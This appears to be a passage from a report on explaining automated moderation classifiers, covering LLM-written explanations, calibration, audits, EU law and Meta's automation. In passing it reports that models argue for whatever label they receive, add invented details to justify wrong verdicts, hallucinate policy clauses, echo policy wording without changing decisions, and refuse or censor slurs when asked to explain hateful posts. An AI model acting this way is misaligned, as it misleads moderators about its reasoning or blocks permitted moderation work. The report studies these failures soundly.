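A second model has even less information about the decision. Suppose a BERT classifier flags "proud to be gay and going to prom" because of the word "gay", and the platform uses a language model to explain the flag. The language model receives the message and the label but none of BERT's internal values, so it can comment on the message, but its explanation of why BERT flagged it would be a guess. The most useful output here would be that the message contains no violation, so developers should at least write a prompt that allows the language model to reject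 the label.

Moderators can't easily tell these designs apart, because the finished paragraphs may look identical. In examples from *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, GPT-5 gives its labels first and then a one-sentence reason. A reasoning model may also have worked through the case beforehand in text the moderator never sees, which would make the displayed sentence a separate account.

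### SMARTER

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, train models to write an explanation and then a label. Much of the training text comes from the models themselves:

1. Fine-tune a model on a general collection of offensive posts with explanations, then on a small number of posts from the target dataset, between 16 and 256 per label.
2. For each of these posts, ask the model to explain why the correct label fits.
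3. Ask it to explain why each wrong label fits.
4. Train it to prefer the explanations for correct labels.

With three possible labels, 100 posts yield 200 pairs of a good and a bad explanation. The last step uses a method called direct preference optimization, which reduces

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(e^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(e^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(e^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(e^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

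Here $e^{+}$ is the explanation with the correct label and $e^{-}$ is the one with a wrong label. $\pi_0$ is the probability the model gave a text before this step, and $\pi$ is the probability it gives now. $\sigma$ maps its input to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If $e^{+}$ becomes twice as likely and $e^{-}$ half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626.

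The researchers used HateXplain and a collection of tweets with implicit hate speech, so the results concern hate speech, not bullying. With 256 posts per label, about 6% of the training data, the preference step raised Llama 3.1's macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.58 to 0.64. The same model trained on all the labels, without explanations, reached 0.72. On the tweets, the version that writes explanations scored higher, 0.69 against 0.62. So written reasons don't always reduce accuracy, and developers can train a model to write them with a fairly small set of examples.

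Nghiem and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini each explanation with its predicted label and asked whether the explanation supported the label. It did in 96.4% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. One of the researchers judged 150 cases independently and agreed almost completely with GPT-4o-mini. Most of the failures were easy to recognise. Llama would describe something offensive in a post and then label it normal, and the other model, T5, would state a label at the start and contradict it at the end. A platform could run the same check on live explanations and hold back the contradictory ones.

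High agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the label. GPT-4o-mini was given the label and the explanation but not the post, so a model that wrote "This post attacks a religious group" under every "hate" label would score 100%, even on posts that don't mention religion. Agreement also doesn't show that the label is right. Llama's best macro-F1 on HateXplain implies that roughly a third of its labels were wrong, yet 97.5% of its explanations supported their labels after preference training, so most of the wrong labels must have come with explanations that supported them.

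Step 3 works because a language model will usually argue for whatever label it receives, which Nghiem and colleagues call a "sycophantic tendency". The training discourages bad explanations, but a model that still picks the wrong label can evidently argue for it.

Fourteen crowdworkers also chose between Llama's and T5's explanations of 342 HateXplain posts. They preferred Llama's for normal posts, by 73 to 25, and had no clear preference for offensive or hateful ones. The researchers had told both models the correct label in advance, so the comparison did not test whether the crowdworkers could spot a convincing defence of a wrong label.

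### Explain the Flag

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built a system that explains hate speech in English, French and Greek. They worried that language models would miss rare slurs, so they compiled vocabularies of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. Each entry describes when the term is hateful and when it isn't. The Greek word "αδερφή", for example, can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men. The system works as follows:

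1. A program searches the text for terms in the vocabulary.
2. If it finds one, a language model reads the entry, works out which meaning applies, decides whether the use is hateful, and writes an explanation of up to 100 words.
3. Separately, a language model reads the text without the vocabulary and gives a decision followed by an explanation.
4. The system flags the text if either route finds hate speech. If both do, a further model call merges the two explanations.

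The reader therefore gets an explanation that the model wrote after deciding. In step 2, the model considers both hateful and neutral readings before it decides, but it is prompted to leave this reasoning, which could have influenced the verdict, out of the explanation and to reuse the phrasing of the vocabulary entry. The merging prompt contains the explanations but not the original text, so the model that merges them cannot detect when one misdescribes that text.

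Liartis and colleagues recruited 18 volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights, cyberbullying and online safety. Three of them labelled each of 1,600 tweets. The volunteers then rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for content (relevance, completeness and correctness). They knew the subject well, but the paper doesn't describe them as professional moderators.

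| Language | Model | Flags that were right | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English | Llama-based | 82% | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French | Llama-based | 92% | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 82% | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The English and French ratings are good, and the vocabulary also improved detection, raising Claude's F1 in English from 0.84 to 0.90. The Greek ratings were lower, which Liartis and colleagues attribute partly to false flags, since explaining a false flag means finding fault with a harmless text. False flags can't be the whole reason, because the Llama-based systems were right equally often in English and Greek, but their Greek explanations scored 0.73 lower for content. The cause is hard to isolate because the English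 and Greek scores came from different models and probably different raters, but a platform shouldn't assume that explanations will be as good in smaller languages as in English.

Fluency scores fell much less than content scores. The Greek explanations still scored above 4 for fluency, but only slightly above the middle of the scale for content. The raters complained most often about irrelevant information and wordiness, and some wrote that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Liartis and colleagues noticed that explanations of misclassified texts tended to add details to justify the verdict. A busy moderator could easily mistake these details for further evidence.

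The system also targets a narrower range of abuse than a school or gaming platform would need. It classifies personal insults and bullying of individuals as harmless unless they attack someone's identity, so it would probably let the pupil's message through.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and newer models

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of models that anyone can download and run. A developer gives the model a written policy and some content, and it generates a chain of reasoning about how the policy applies, followed by a conclusion. A school could, in principle, write a policy that mentions repetition and power, and give the model the whole session. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published ready-made policies for products used by teenagers.

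OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is more cautious about the reasoning than ROOST is. OpenAI didn't train the reasoning itself to meet any standard, a choice it connects with keeping such text useful for monitoring. It warns that the reasoning can therefore contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. For example, a moderator might read that a message breaks a clause that isn't in the policy. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens. The model's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. A paid reviewer presumably counts as a practitioner, but it is less clear whether a volunteer or teacher does.

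The verdicts are good for models of this size but far from perfect. On an internal test that applied several policies to each text, the larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's in-house version. The test is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right for only 47% of texts. On a public set of moderation examples, the larger and smaller models both had an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI reports no separate classification result for bullying and acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

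A short policy leaves many cases open. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) adds a longer "playbook", learned from labelled posts, with guidance on cases such as self-reference and speech that condemns bigotry. One version, developed with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reached a macro-F1 of 68.35% on HateXplain. That is modest for a recent model, though HateXplain's labels contain many errors. Moderators could at least read the playbook and object to it, which they can't do with a trained classifier's weights.

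*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, small NVIDIA model that either returns a verdict directly or first writes a short passage applying the policy. It is meant mainly for checking conversations with AI assistants. On tests with custom policies, its average F1 was 0.85 in both modes. This suggests that the model usually doesn't need the written reasoning to reach its verdict, though the two modes may still differ on individual texts. For part of the training data, a much larger model wrote the reasoning passages and another model shortened them, so Nemotron learned to imitate another model's way of explaining.

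### Softened words and borrowed policy language

Companies train language models to avoid offensive language, which makes it harder for the models to explain it. Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, asked several models to clean up and explain toxic comments and hateful memes. The models often refused, or censored and paraphrased the words that made the text hateful. Liartis and colleagues had the same problem and replaced the standard Llama model with a less restricted variant. Newer models may still do this. In *GMP*, GPT-5's explanation of one verdict mentions "derogatory slurs against LGBTQ+ people and Black people" without identifying the slurs. A moderator who doesn't recognise a coded term would learn that the post contains a slur but not which word it is.

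Meguellati and colleagues solved this by asking for a list of "triggers", the offensive expressions in the post, along with the explanation. They wanted the text for training other classifiers, but the list would also help moderators, who could check each expression against the post. A program could catch some invented reasons by checking whether the quoted words appear in the post.

Policy language in an explanation is harder to check. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The study compared a basic prompt with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to the definitions, which supports the case for written policies. But the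 definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A model can therefore repeat a platform's rule accurately in its explanation while judging posts much as it did before it had the rule. The general-purpose models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current models may follow definitions better.

Background knowledge can fix some of a language model's errors. Kath and colleagues describe GLlama Alarm, which gives a model facts from encyclopedias and other knowledge bases. Without these facts, models tended to overreact to sensitive terms and to write vague explanations with faulty reasoning or cultural assumptions. The facts reduced these failures and brought the explanations closer to expert judgments. Knowledge bases can define a slur, but they don't record whether two people in a chat are friends.

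### Cost and delay

Generating explanations with a language model costs much less than paying people to write them. Meguellati and colleagues spent about $1,100 on captions and explanations by crowdworkers for 2,000 memes, while language models processed 9,500 memes for $3 to $30, depending on the model. At the higher price, a million messages would cost about $3,200. A small service could afford that, but the total would be large for a platform with billions of messages, and long reasoning costs more. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

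Delay can be a bigger obstacle. If a model needs three seconds to reason about each message, one copy of it would take nearly 35 days to work through the million messages in the earlier example, but only one day to work through the 28,800 that a fast classifier had flagged. Nemotron takes about 0.033 seconds to return a verdict without reasoning, and Singh and colleagues recommend that mode where speed matters. *LPG* (2026) shortens the output instead. Its model analyses the intent of a text, assesses only the rules that seem relevant, and ends with a phrase such as "unsafe, policy 3". A moderator can read that phrase in under a second but must still find the violation in the text.

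The usual remedy is to send only hard cases to the large model. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to select the content its Safety Reasoner examines. This works well if the fast classifier can identify the hard cases, but bullying often looks like an easy, harmless case. A classifier that reads one message at a time would score "See you at lunch :)" near zero, so the message would never reach the large model, which could have read the conversation and explained the threat.

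## The case for limits, audits and appeals over explanations

The explanation for one flag can be sensible even when the classifier is wrong about many others. A moderator who reads ten good explanations and agrees with all of them has learned little about how the classifier handles posts in Arabic, jokes between friends, or the messages it never flagged. Explanations are also useful only if someone reads them, and no moderator does when a platform removes a message automatically.

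Some researchers and campaigners therefore care less about explaining individual decisions. They want moderators to know where the classifier tends to fail, so that it doesn't act alone in those cases. They also want outsiders to test it and people whose posts it removes to have an appeal that can succeed. They doubt that anyone can learn much about the system from the reason given for one decision, though few of them consider explanations worthless.

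### Confidence scores and routing

A harassment classifier's score looks like a probability, but it is one only if the classifier is calibrated, so that 90% of the messages scoring 0.9 really are bullying:

$$\Pr(\text{bullying}\mid\text{score}=s)=s$$

A platform can check this by having moderators label a random sample of messages at each level. If only 70% of the messages near 0.9 are bullying, it can display 0.7 instead. The check doesn't require looking inside the model, so it also works for a rented service or for a language model that states its confidence as a percentage.

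Calibrated scores let a platform decide which messages need a person. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is bullying, $r$ the cost of a moderator's review, $c_w$ the cost of removing a harmless message, and $c_m$ the cost of leaving bullying up. If moderators always decide correctly, the cheapest policy is

$$\text{remove automatically if }(1-p)\,c_w<r,\qquad\text{leave up if }p\,c_m<r,$$

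with everything else going to a moderator. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a wrongful removal 20 and a missed case of bullying 10. The platform should then remove messages above 0.95, ignore those below 0.10 and send the rest to the queue. If the scores are too high, the policy does damage. When only 70% of the messages scored 0.96 are bullying, removing one automatically has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, six times the cost of a review.

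Calibration also doesn't carry over from one forum to another. On a forum where 10% of messages are bullying, a calibrated score of 0.9 means nine bullying messages for every harmless one. On a forum where only 1% are bullying, the ratio of harmless to bullying messages is 11 times as high. If the messages are otherwise similar, a score of 0.9 there means nine bullying messages for every 11 harmless ones, so only 45% of messages with that score are bullying.

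A classifier's scores can be accurate on average but often wrong for one group. Suppose 1,000 messages score 0.9. Of these, 900 are in standard English and 95% of them are bullying, while 100 are in a dialect and only 45% of them are bullying. The overall share is 90%, which matches the score, so the classifier passes the check even though more than half of its confident flags on the dialect are wrong. Moderators may not notice bad scores either, since in one experiment people rated real and random confidence scores alike.

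Hartmann and colleagues describe how customers of commercial moderation services use the scores. Some show them to a moderator who decides each case, some send only messages near the threshold to a person, and some delete everything above it. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely used Perspective service, discourages full automation and explains to customers how a toxicity score of 0.7 differs from one of 0.9. Most other services let customers set the threshold with little guidance. Reviewing only the messages near the threshold saves work, but it assumes that most of the classifier's mistakes have scores in that range. Moderators don't see the other mistakes unless someone complains.

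### Rules for when the model may act alone

A threshold treats all messages with the same score alike, even if the classifier is reliable on some kinds of message and poor on others. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people write rules in advance to define where the model can be trusted. The model acts alone on messages covered by those rules, and the rest go to manual review or a different model.

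In their experiment, a rule was a single word. AutoModerator, Reddit's pattern-matching tool, can report every comment that contains a given word, but a delegation rule reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model also predicts that it is toxic. Suppose 1,000 comments contain "idiot" and 600 of them are toxic. Reporting all of them is right 60% of the time. If the model flags 580 of them and 540 of those are toxic, the delegation rule is right 93% of the time. For a set of words $R$, the measure is

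$$\text{precision}(R)=\frac{\text{toxic comments that contain a word in }R\text{ and that the model flags}}{\text{all comments that contain a word in }R\text{ and that the model flags}}$$

The researchers trained a model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. One part picks out words from a comment, and the other makes a prediction from those words alone. They recruited 240 crowdworkers, excluding six who failed a check, and had them write at least ten rules each. Half worked with other Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. Even with a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of its Reddit flags were right. Participants earned a bonus for rules that reported many toxic comments and few harmless ones, but nobody told them how accurate the model was.

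Each participant used one of four versions of the tool. In every version, they could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. The simplest version showed nothing about the model, and its users wrote AutoModerator-style rules. Another showed the model's prediction for each comment. A third also highlighted the words behind each prediction of toxicity, and the last added a list of the 15 words that the model relied on most often.

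The delegation rules made the model more precise on both sets of comments. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat the AutoModerator-style rules. On Reddit it didn't, because the model was so weak that people could find few words on which to trust it. The researchers had already run a version of the model on a real subreddit, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

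According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, neither type of explanation, the highlights or the word list, significantly improved the precision of people's rules. On Reddit, people who saw the list wrote slightly less precise sets of rules than people who saw only predictions. The list helped participants write rules faster, but they seem to have copied words from it without checking them carefully. One was a common swear word that signals an attack in Wikipedia comments but often appears in friendly comments on Reddit.

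This is fairly good evidence for the sceptics, since the highlights showed the only words the model used for its prediction. The explanations weren't misleading, but they still didn't help people find the model's limits. But Lai and colleagues stress that crowdworkers know less than moderators about a platform's conversations, and the participants spent only about ten minutes on the task. The comments were also toxic, not specifically bullying. The experiment didn't test the kind of rule that might be useful for bullying, such as letting the model act alone only if the same sender has written to the same person several times that week.

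Reddit moderators have long used readable rules. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 of them about AutoModerator, in a study that Lai and colleagues summarise. AutoModerator made moderation more efficient, and Lai and colleagues consider moderators' full control over it its great advantage. But it sometimes created extra work, and the interviews showed a need for tools that monitor how well the rules work. A moderator can easily understand a rule against "whale", but needs a count of its mistakes to realise that most of the comments it catches come from a discussion of marine life.

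### Testing classifiers from outside

An audit measures the errors of a whole classifier. The auditor sends it texts with known labels and counts the harmless ones it flags and the abusive ones it misses. This requires no access to the model's internals and no cooperation from the company beyond an account.

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited five services, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They used four sets of English texts, each split about evenly between toxic or hateful examples and harmless ones. These are the error rates on two of the sets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments with mostly open abuse, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains many stereotypes and veiled insults.

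| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | Social Bias: harmless flagged | Social Bias: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

A moderator could use these numbers directly. Google's service would wrongly flag harmless comments, but a comment it left unflagged would probably be fine. With OpenAI's or Perspective's, more than half of the veiled hate would not appear in the queue. Explaining an individual flag would not reveal either problem.

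The best service depends on how common abuse is. Amazon had the highest accuracy on the Civil Comments dataset, 92.2% compared with 87.8% for Perspective. But if only 1% of comments were toxic, about 11% of Amazon's flags would be correct, compared with about 19% of Perspective's, because Perspective flags fewer harmless comments. The comparison may favor Perspective because Jigsaw, which develops it, also published the dataset.

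The results for particular groups were sometimes far worse than the averages. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset. The service flagged 385 of the 400. In another test, the researchers replaced a majority group's name with a minority's in otherwise identical sentences. Across the services, terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase would be enough to get a harmless sentence flagged if it had originally scored 0.3.

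The audit also showed that some errors come from the threshold rather than the model. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful statement scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so the scores separated the two kinds reasonably well. A customer who knew this could quickly lower the threshold, which would catch much more hate but also flag more harmless statements.

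Errors in an audit's labels make its results less accurate. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 supposed false flags and 1,086 supposed misses. Depending on the service, they judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false flags were on hateful posts, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were on posts that weren't hateful. Results also go out of date as companies update their models. Jigsaw has announced that it will end Perspective after 2026, so platforms that relied on it will need a replacement and new tests.

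For cyberbullying, the larger problem is that all four datasets consist of single texts about groups. To audit a bullying classifier properly, someone would have to assemble whole sessions, labeled by people who had read them. Finding missed cases on a live platform also takes a lot of work. In the earlier example, 1,000 bullying messages were among the 971,200 that the classifier didn't flag, so a random sample of 5,000 unflagged messages would contain only about five bullying messages. Auditors could find more by starting with messages that users had reported, but would learn little about victims who stay silent.

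### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires some of what this view recommends. It covers content that is illegal or breaks a platform's own rules, so it applies to much bullying that no criminal law forbids.

Article 15 requires online services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. Services that use automated tools must describe them, state their purpose, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, along with any safeguards. Very large platforms must also break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. But the article doesn't prescribe a test set or a formula. A company could report the share of removals that it reversed on appeal. That share looks low if few people appeal, and it leaves out bullying that was missed.

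Article 17 gives a person whose post or account a platform restricts a right to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must cover the following:

- what the platform did, such as removing the post or suspending the account, and for how long and in which countries where that is relevant
- the facts it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post
- whether it used automated tools to find the post or to make the decision
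- the law or the rule that the post broke, and why
- how to challenge the decision

For the pupil's message, a platform could write: "We removed your comment of 3 May because it tells another user that a group doesn't want them at an event, which our bullying rule forbids. Software found the comment and made the decision. You can complain through this form." That would probably satisfy the article. The statement doesn't have to reveal the score, the threshold, the words that raised the score, the model's name or its training data. The platform could explain the rule violation from the comment's text alone, even if the classifier had reacted to something else. The article also protects the person who posted the message, not the moderator, so a platform can comply fully while giving its reviewers only a flag.

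Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets people complain to an online platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision. A victim of bullying can therefore complain if they reported a post and the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The wording allows software to prepare a decision and doesn't specify how long a person must look at the case. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties in Articles 15 and 20.

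*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 37 also requires independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Another article gives approved researchers access to these platforms' data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that these rules don't cover a separate moderation service such as Perspective, even though many websites may depend on its scores.

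### Meta's move to language models

Meta's move to automate moderation in 2026 shows why sceptics consider these protections urgent. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years to find and remove serious violations such as scams and illegal content. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models and would cut back on the outside firms that supply human reviewers. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

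In July, the New York Times described people who had lost their accounts by mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her that she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and said she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

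Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. If so, the cases aren't evidence that language models make more mistakes, but they are still evidence about appeals. Constantin describes the refusal Hanson received as automated, whereas according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The practice may have changed, or a person may have approved what a machine proposed. Hanson had no way to tell. Since she works in Portugal, the DSA's rule on human supervision would presumably apply to her, but that rule is hard to enforce if nobody can check whether the company followed it.

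Meta defends the change by saying that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures to the press in the summer and repeated them in November. They are encouraging but hard to use. If people made 1,000 mistakes on a test, the new systems made about 870, but Meta hasn't said whether that was out of 5,000 decisions or 50,000. If the systems make 20% more decisions than people did, they make about 4% more mistakes in total. The figures are averages over tests that outsiders can't repeat, and Meta hasn't given separate results for bullying.

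Employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people on average but more in Swahili, and staff who hear about the Swahili cases will think it works badly. Meta could settle much of the disagreement by publishing error rates for each language and each rule, which would not require it to explain individual decisions.

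Companies' after-the-fact explanations haven't settled much. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that a Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, Meta attributed restrictions on President Lula's campaign to technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, which a random fault wouldn't explain. They also told the electoral court that Meta had not met a requirement to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Neither case concerned bullying, but an auditor would argue as the prosecutors did, by comparing many decisions rather than relying on the reason given for any of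 them.

### What the Oversight Board and EFF recommend

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, conditionally supports using language models in moderation. In March it said they could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, reduce reviewers' distressing work, and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warned about bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are common in bullying. It called for independent oversight during the transition and for enough data to judge how well the systems perform.

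The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announced research that should lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how companies should route difficult cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit these systems. Meta has given the Board confidential early access to the new enforcement system, so the Board can base its advice on evidence that other researchers may be unable to check.

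The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepts in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) that companies will keep using automation, and sets out conditions for it. The EFF recommends that software help human moderators, for example by sorting the queue, rather than replace them. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation and regularly audit it for bias, paying particular attention to marginalised groups, conflict zones and languages with little data. They should also assess its effects on human rights and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. Users should be able to appeal and add context, and a human moderator should decide promptly. The EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation.

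EFF asks companies to be open about when they use automation, but none of its recommendations requires them to explain how a model reached a particular decision. It also cites the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for platforms, which permit automated removal only where there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. This is close to conditional delegation, since the software may act only where it is accurate enough.

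Appeals take a lot of moderator time. If 5% of the 28,800 people flagged in the earlier example appealed and each appeal took a moderator ten minutes, the reviews would take 240 hours, more than seven times the 32 hours needed to clear the whole queue at four seconds per item. EFF's standard may be realistic for account bans but difficult to meet for every deleted comment. A platform could reduce the load by removing fewer messages automatically, which EFF would probably prefer.

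### An appeal needs something to contest

Supporters of explanations reply that an appeal does little for someone who doesn't know what to argue against. If the platform tells the pupil only that the message was "bullying", the pupil can do little more than deny it. Told that the message seemed to exclude someone from an event, the pupil can see which facts are missing and answer that the recipient had flu, wanted to come anyway, and got the joke. Hanson knew that Meta had accused her of fraud and deception, but she wouldn't know from the category alone which of her posts or payments to defend.

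The DSA reflects this argument. Article 17 requires the statement of reasons to be specific enough for the person to use the available appeals effectively. The law therefore treats reasons and appeals as parts of the same protection, regardless of how reasons affect flagged users' trust. Sekwenz and colleagues, who study how people report illegal posts, similarly argue that users must be able to understand and challenge automated reasoning.

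Sceptics can accept this and still doubt the value of explaining the model. The pupil needs to know which message broke which rule and why. A moderator can write that after reading the conversation, without knowing how the classifier calculated its score. Whoever decides the appeal has to judge the message afresh, and a report that "home" raised the score by 0.2 does not help them decide whether the pupil was bullying anyone. The most useful information for Rodney might have been a list of the offending posts with the login time and device for each, which could have shown whether someone else had posted them.

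The model's own reasons matter when the complaint is about the classifier itself. Someone may suspect that a platform removed a post because it contained the word "gay". A fair appeal can restore the post without establishing whether the word caused the removal, and the classifier will make the same mistake the next day. An audit can show that the word raises scores across thousands of posts, but auditors also want to know which other words have the same effect. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find such words, including "Israeli" and "Chinese", which the services had linked to hate but which weren't on the researchers' list of identity terms.

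## Do the explanations report what the classifier used?

Hartmann and colleagues' search for suspect words works only if the moderation services reacted to the words that SHAP picked out. Moderators who read explanations rely on the same assumption. People who want to give them highlighted words, concepts or written reasons generally expect these to reflect the computation behind a flag. Critics say that the explanations are often plausible but not faithful, meaning that they look right but don't reflect that computation. A moderator can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so researchers change the message or the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

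### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is how far a classifier's score falls when a program removes the rationale from a message. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the program keeps only the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

where $f$ is the score, $x$ the message, $r$ the rationale and $x\setminus r$ the message without it. The names are a little confusing, because a good rationale has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency.

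In the earlier example, "you whale" scored 0.75, "you" alone 0.10 and "whale" alone 0.15. If the rationale is "whale", comprehensiveness is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. The message scores high only with "whale" in it, but the word alone isn't enough. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which credits both measures to DeYoung and colleagues (2020), also gives a version that allows for the score of a blank input. "Whale" gets 0.14 on that scale, where 0 means the rationale does no better than a blank message and 1 means it keeps the full score.

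An explanation can score well on both measures by highlighting too much. If the rationale is all of "you whale", comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0, the best possible results, but the moderator has learned nothing. For this reason, researchers usually fix the number of words. In the X-MuTeST study, Rehman and colleagues took the five highest-rated words in each post. Five is reasonable for their Hindi and English posts, which average about 19 words, but their Telugu posts average 6.5. Removing five words from those leaves almost nothing, so a high comprehensiveness score in Telugu means little.

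Critics also object to the deletions themselves. Without "wants you" and "stay", the pupil's message becomes "nobody there, home lol". A classifier may never have seen text like this in training, so its score could fall because the fragment is strange and not because the missing words mattered. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* describes problems with the obvious alternatives too. Developers can put BERT's mask token in the gap, but a fine-tuned classifier hasn't seen masks since its original training. They can also have BERT fill the gap, but it guesses the original word about half the time, so predictable words look unimportant even if they affect the score.

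### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers argued early on about whether attention weights are faithful explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that the weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that they could often find very different weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. Such weights can exist because a network has usually mixed information from different words before it computes attention. In "you absolute whale", the numbers for "absolute" may already carry information about "whale", so attention could move from one word to the other without changing the score much.

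Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real model has to learn to compute them by the same method for all texts. They also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations. The dispute was partly about what "explanation" means, and much of it concerned recurrent networks like the BiRNN, which few platforms would choose now.

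In practice, the faithfulness of attention needs to be tested on each classifier. Mathew and colleagues did this for hate speech and found that training BERT on human rationales made its attention less faithful, as measured by sufficiency.

### Attribution methods on hate speech classifiers

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* avoids fragments by replacing words instead of deleting them. A program masks random groups of words, and a language model based on GPT-2 fills each gap with one to seven tokens. The researchers trained this model only on harmless posts, so that the new words would be unlikely to cause a flag themselves. They then calculated two numbers for each word:

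- Necessity is roughly the share of variants in which replacing the word changes the verdict from hateful to not hateful.
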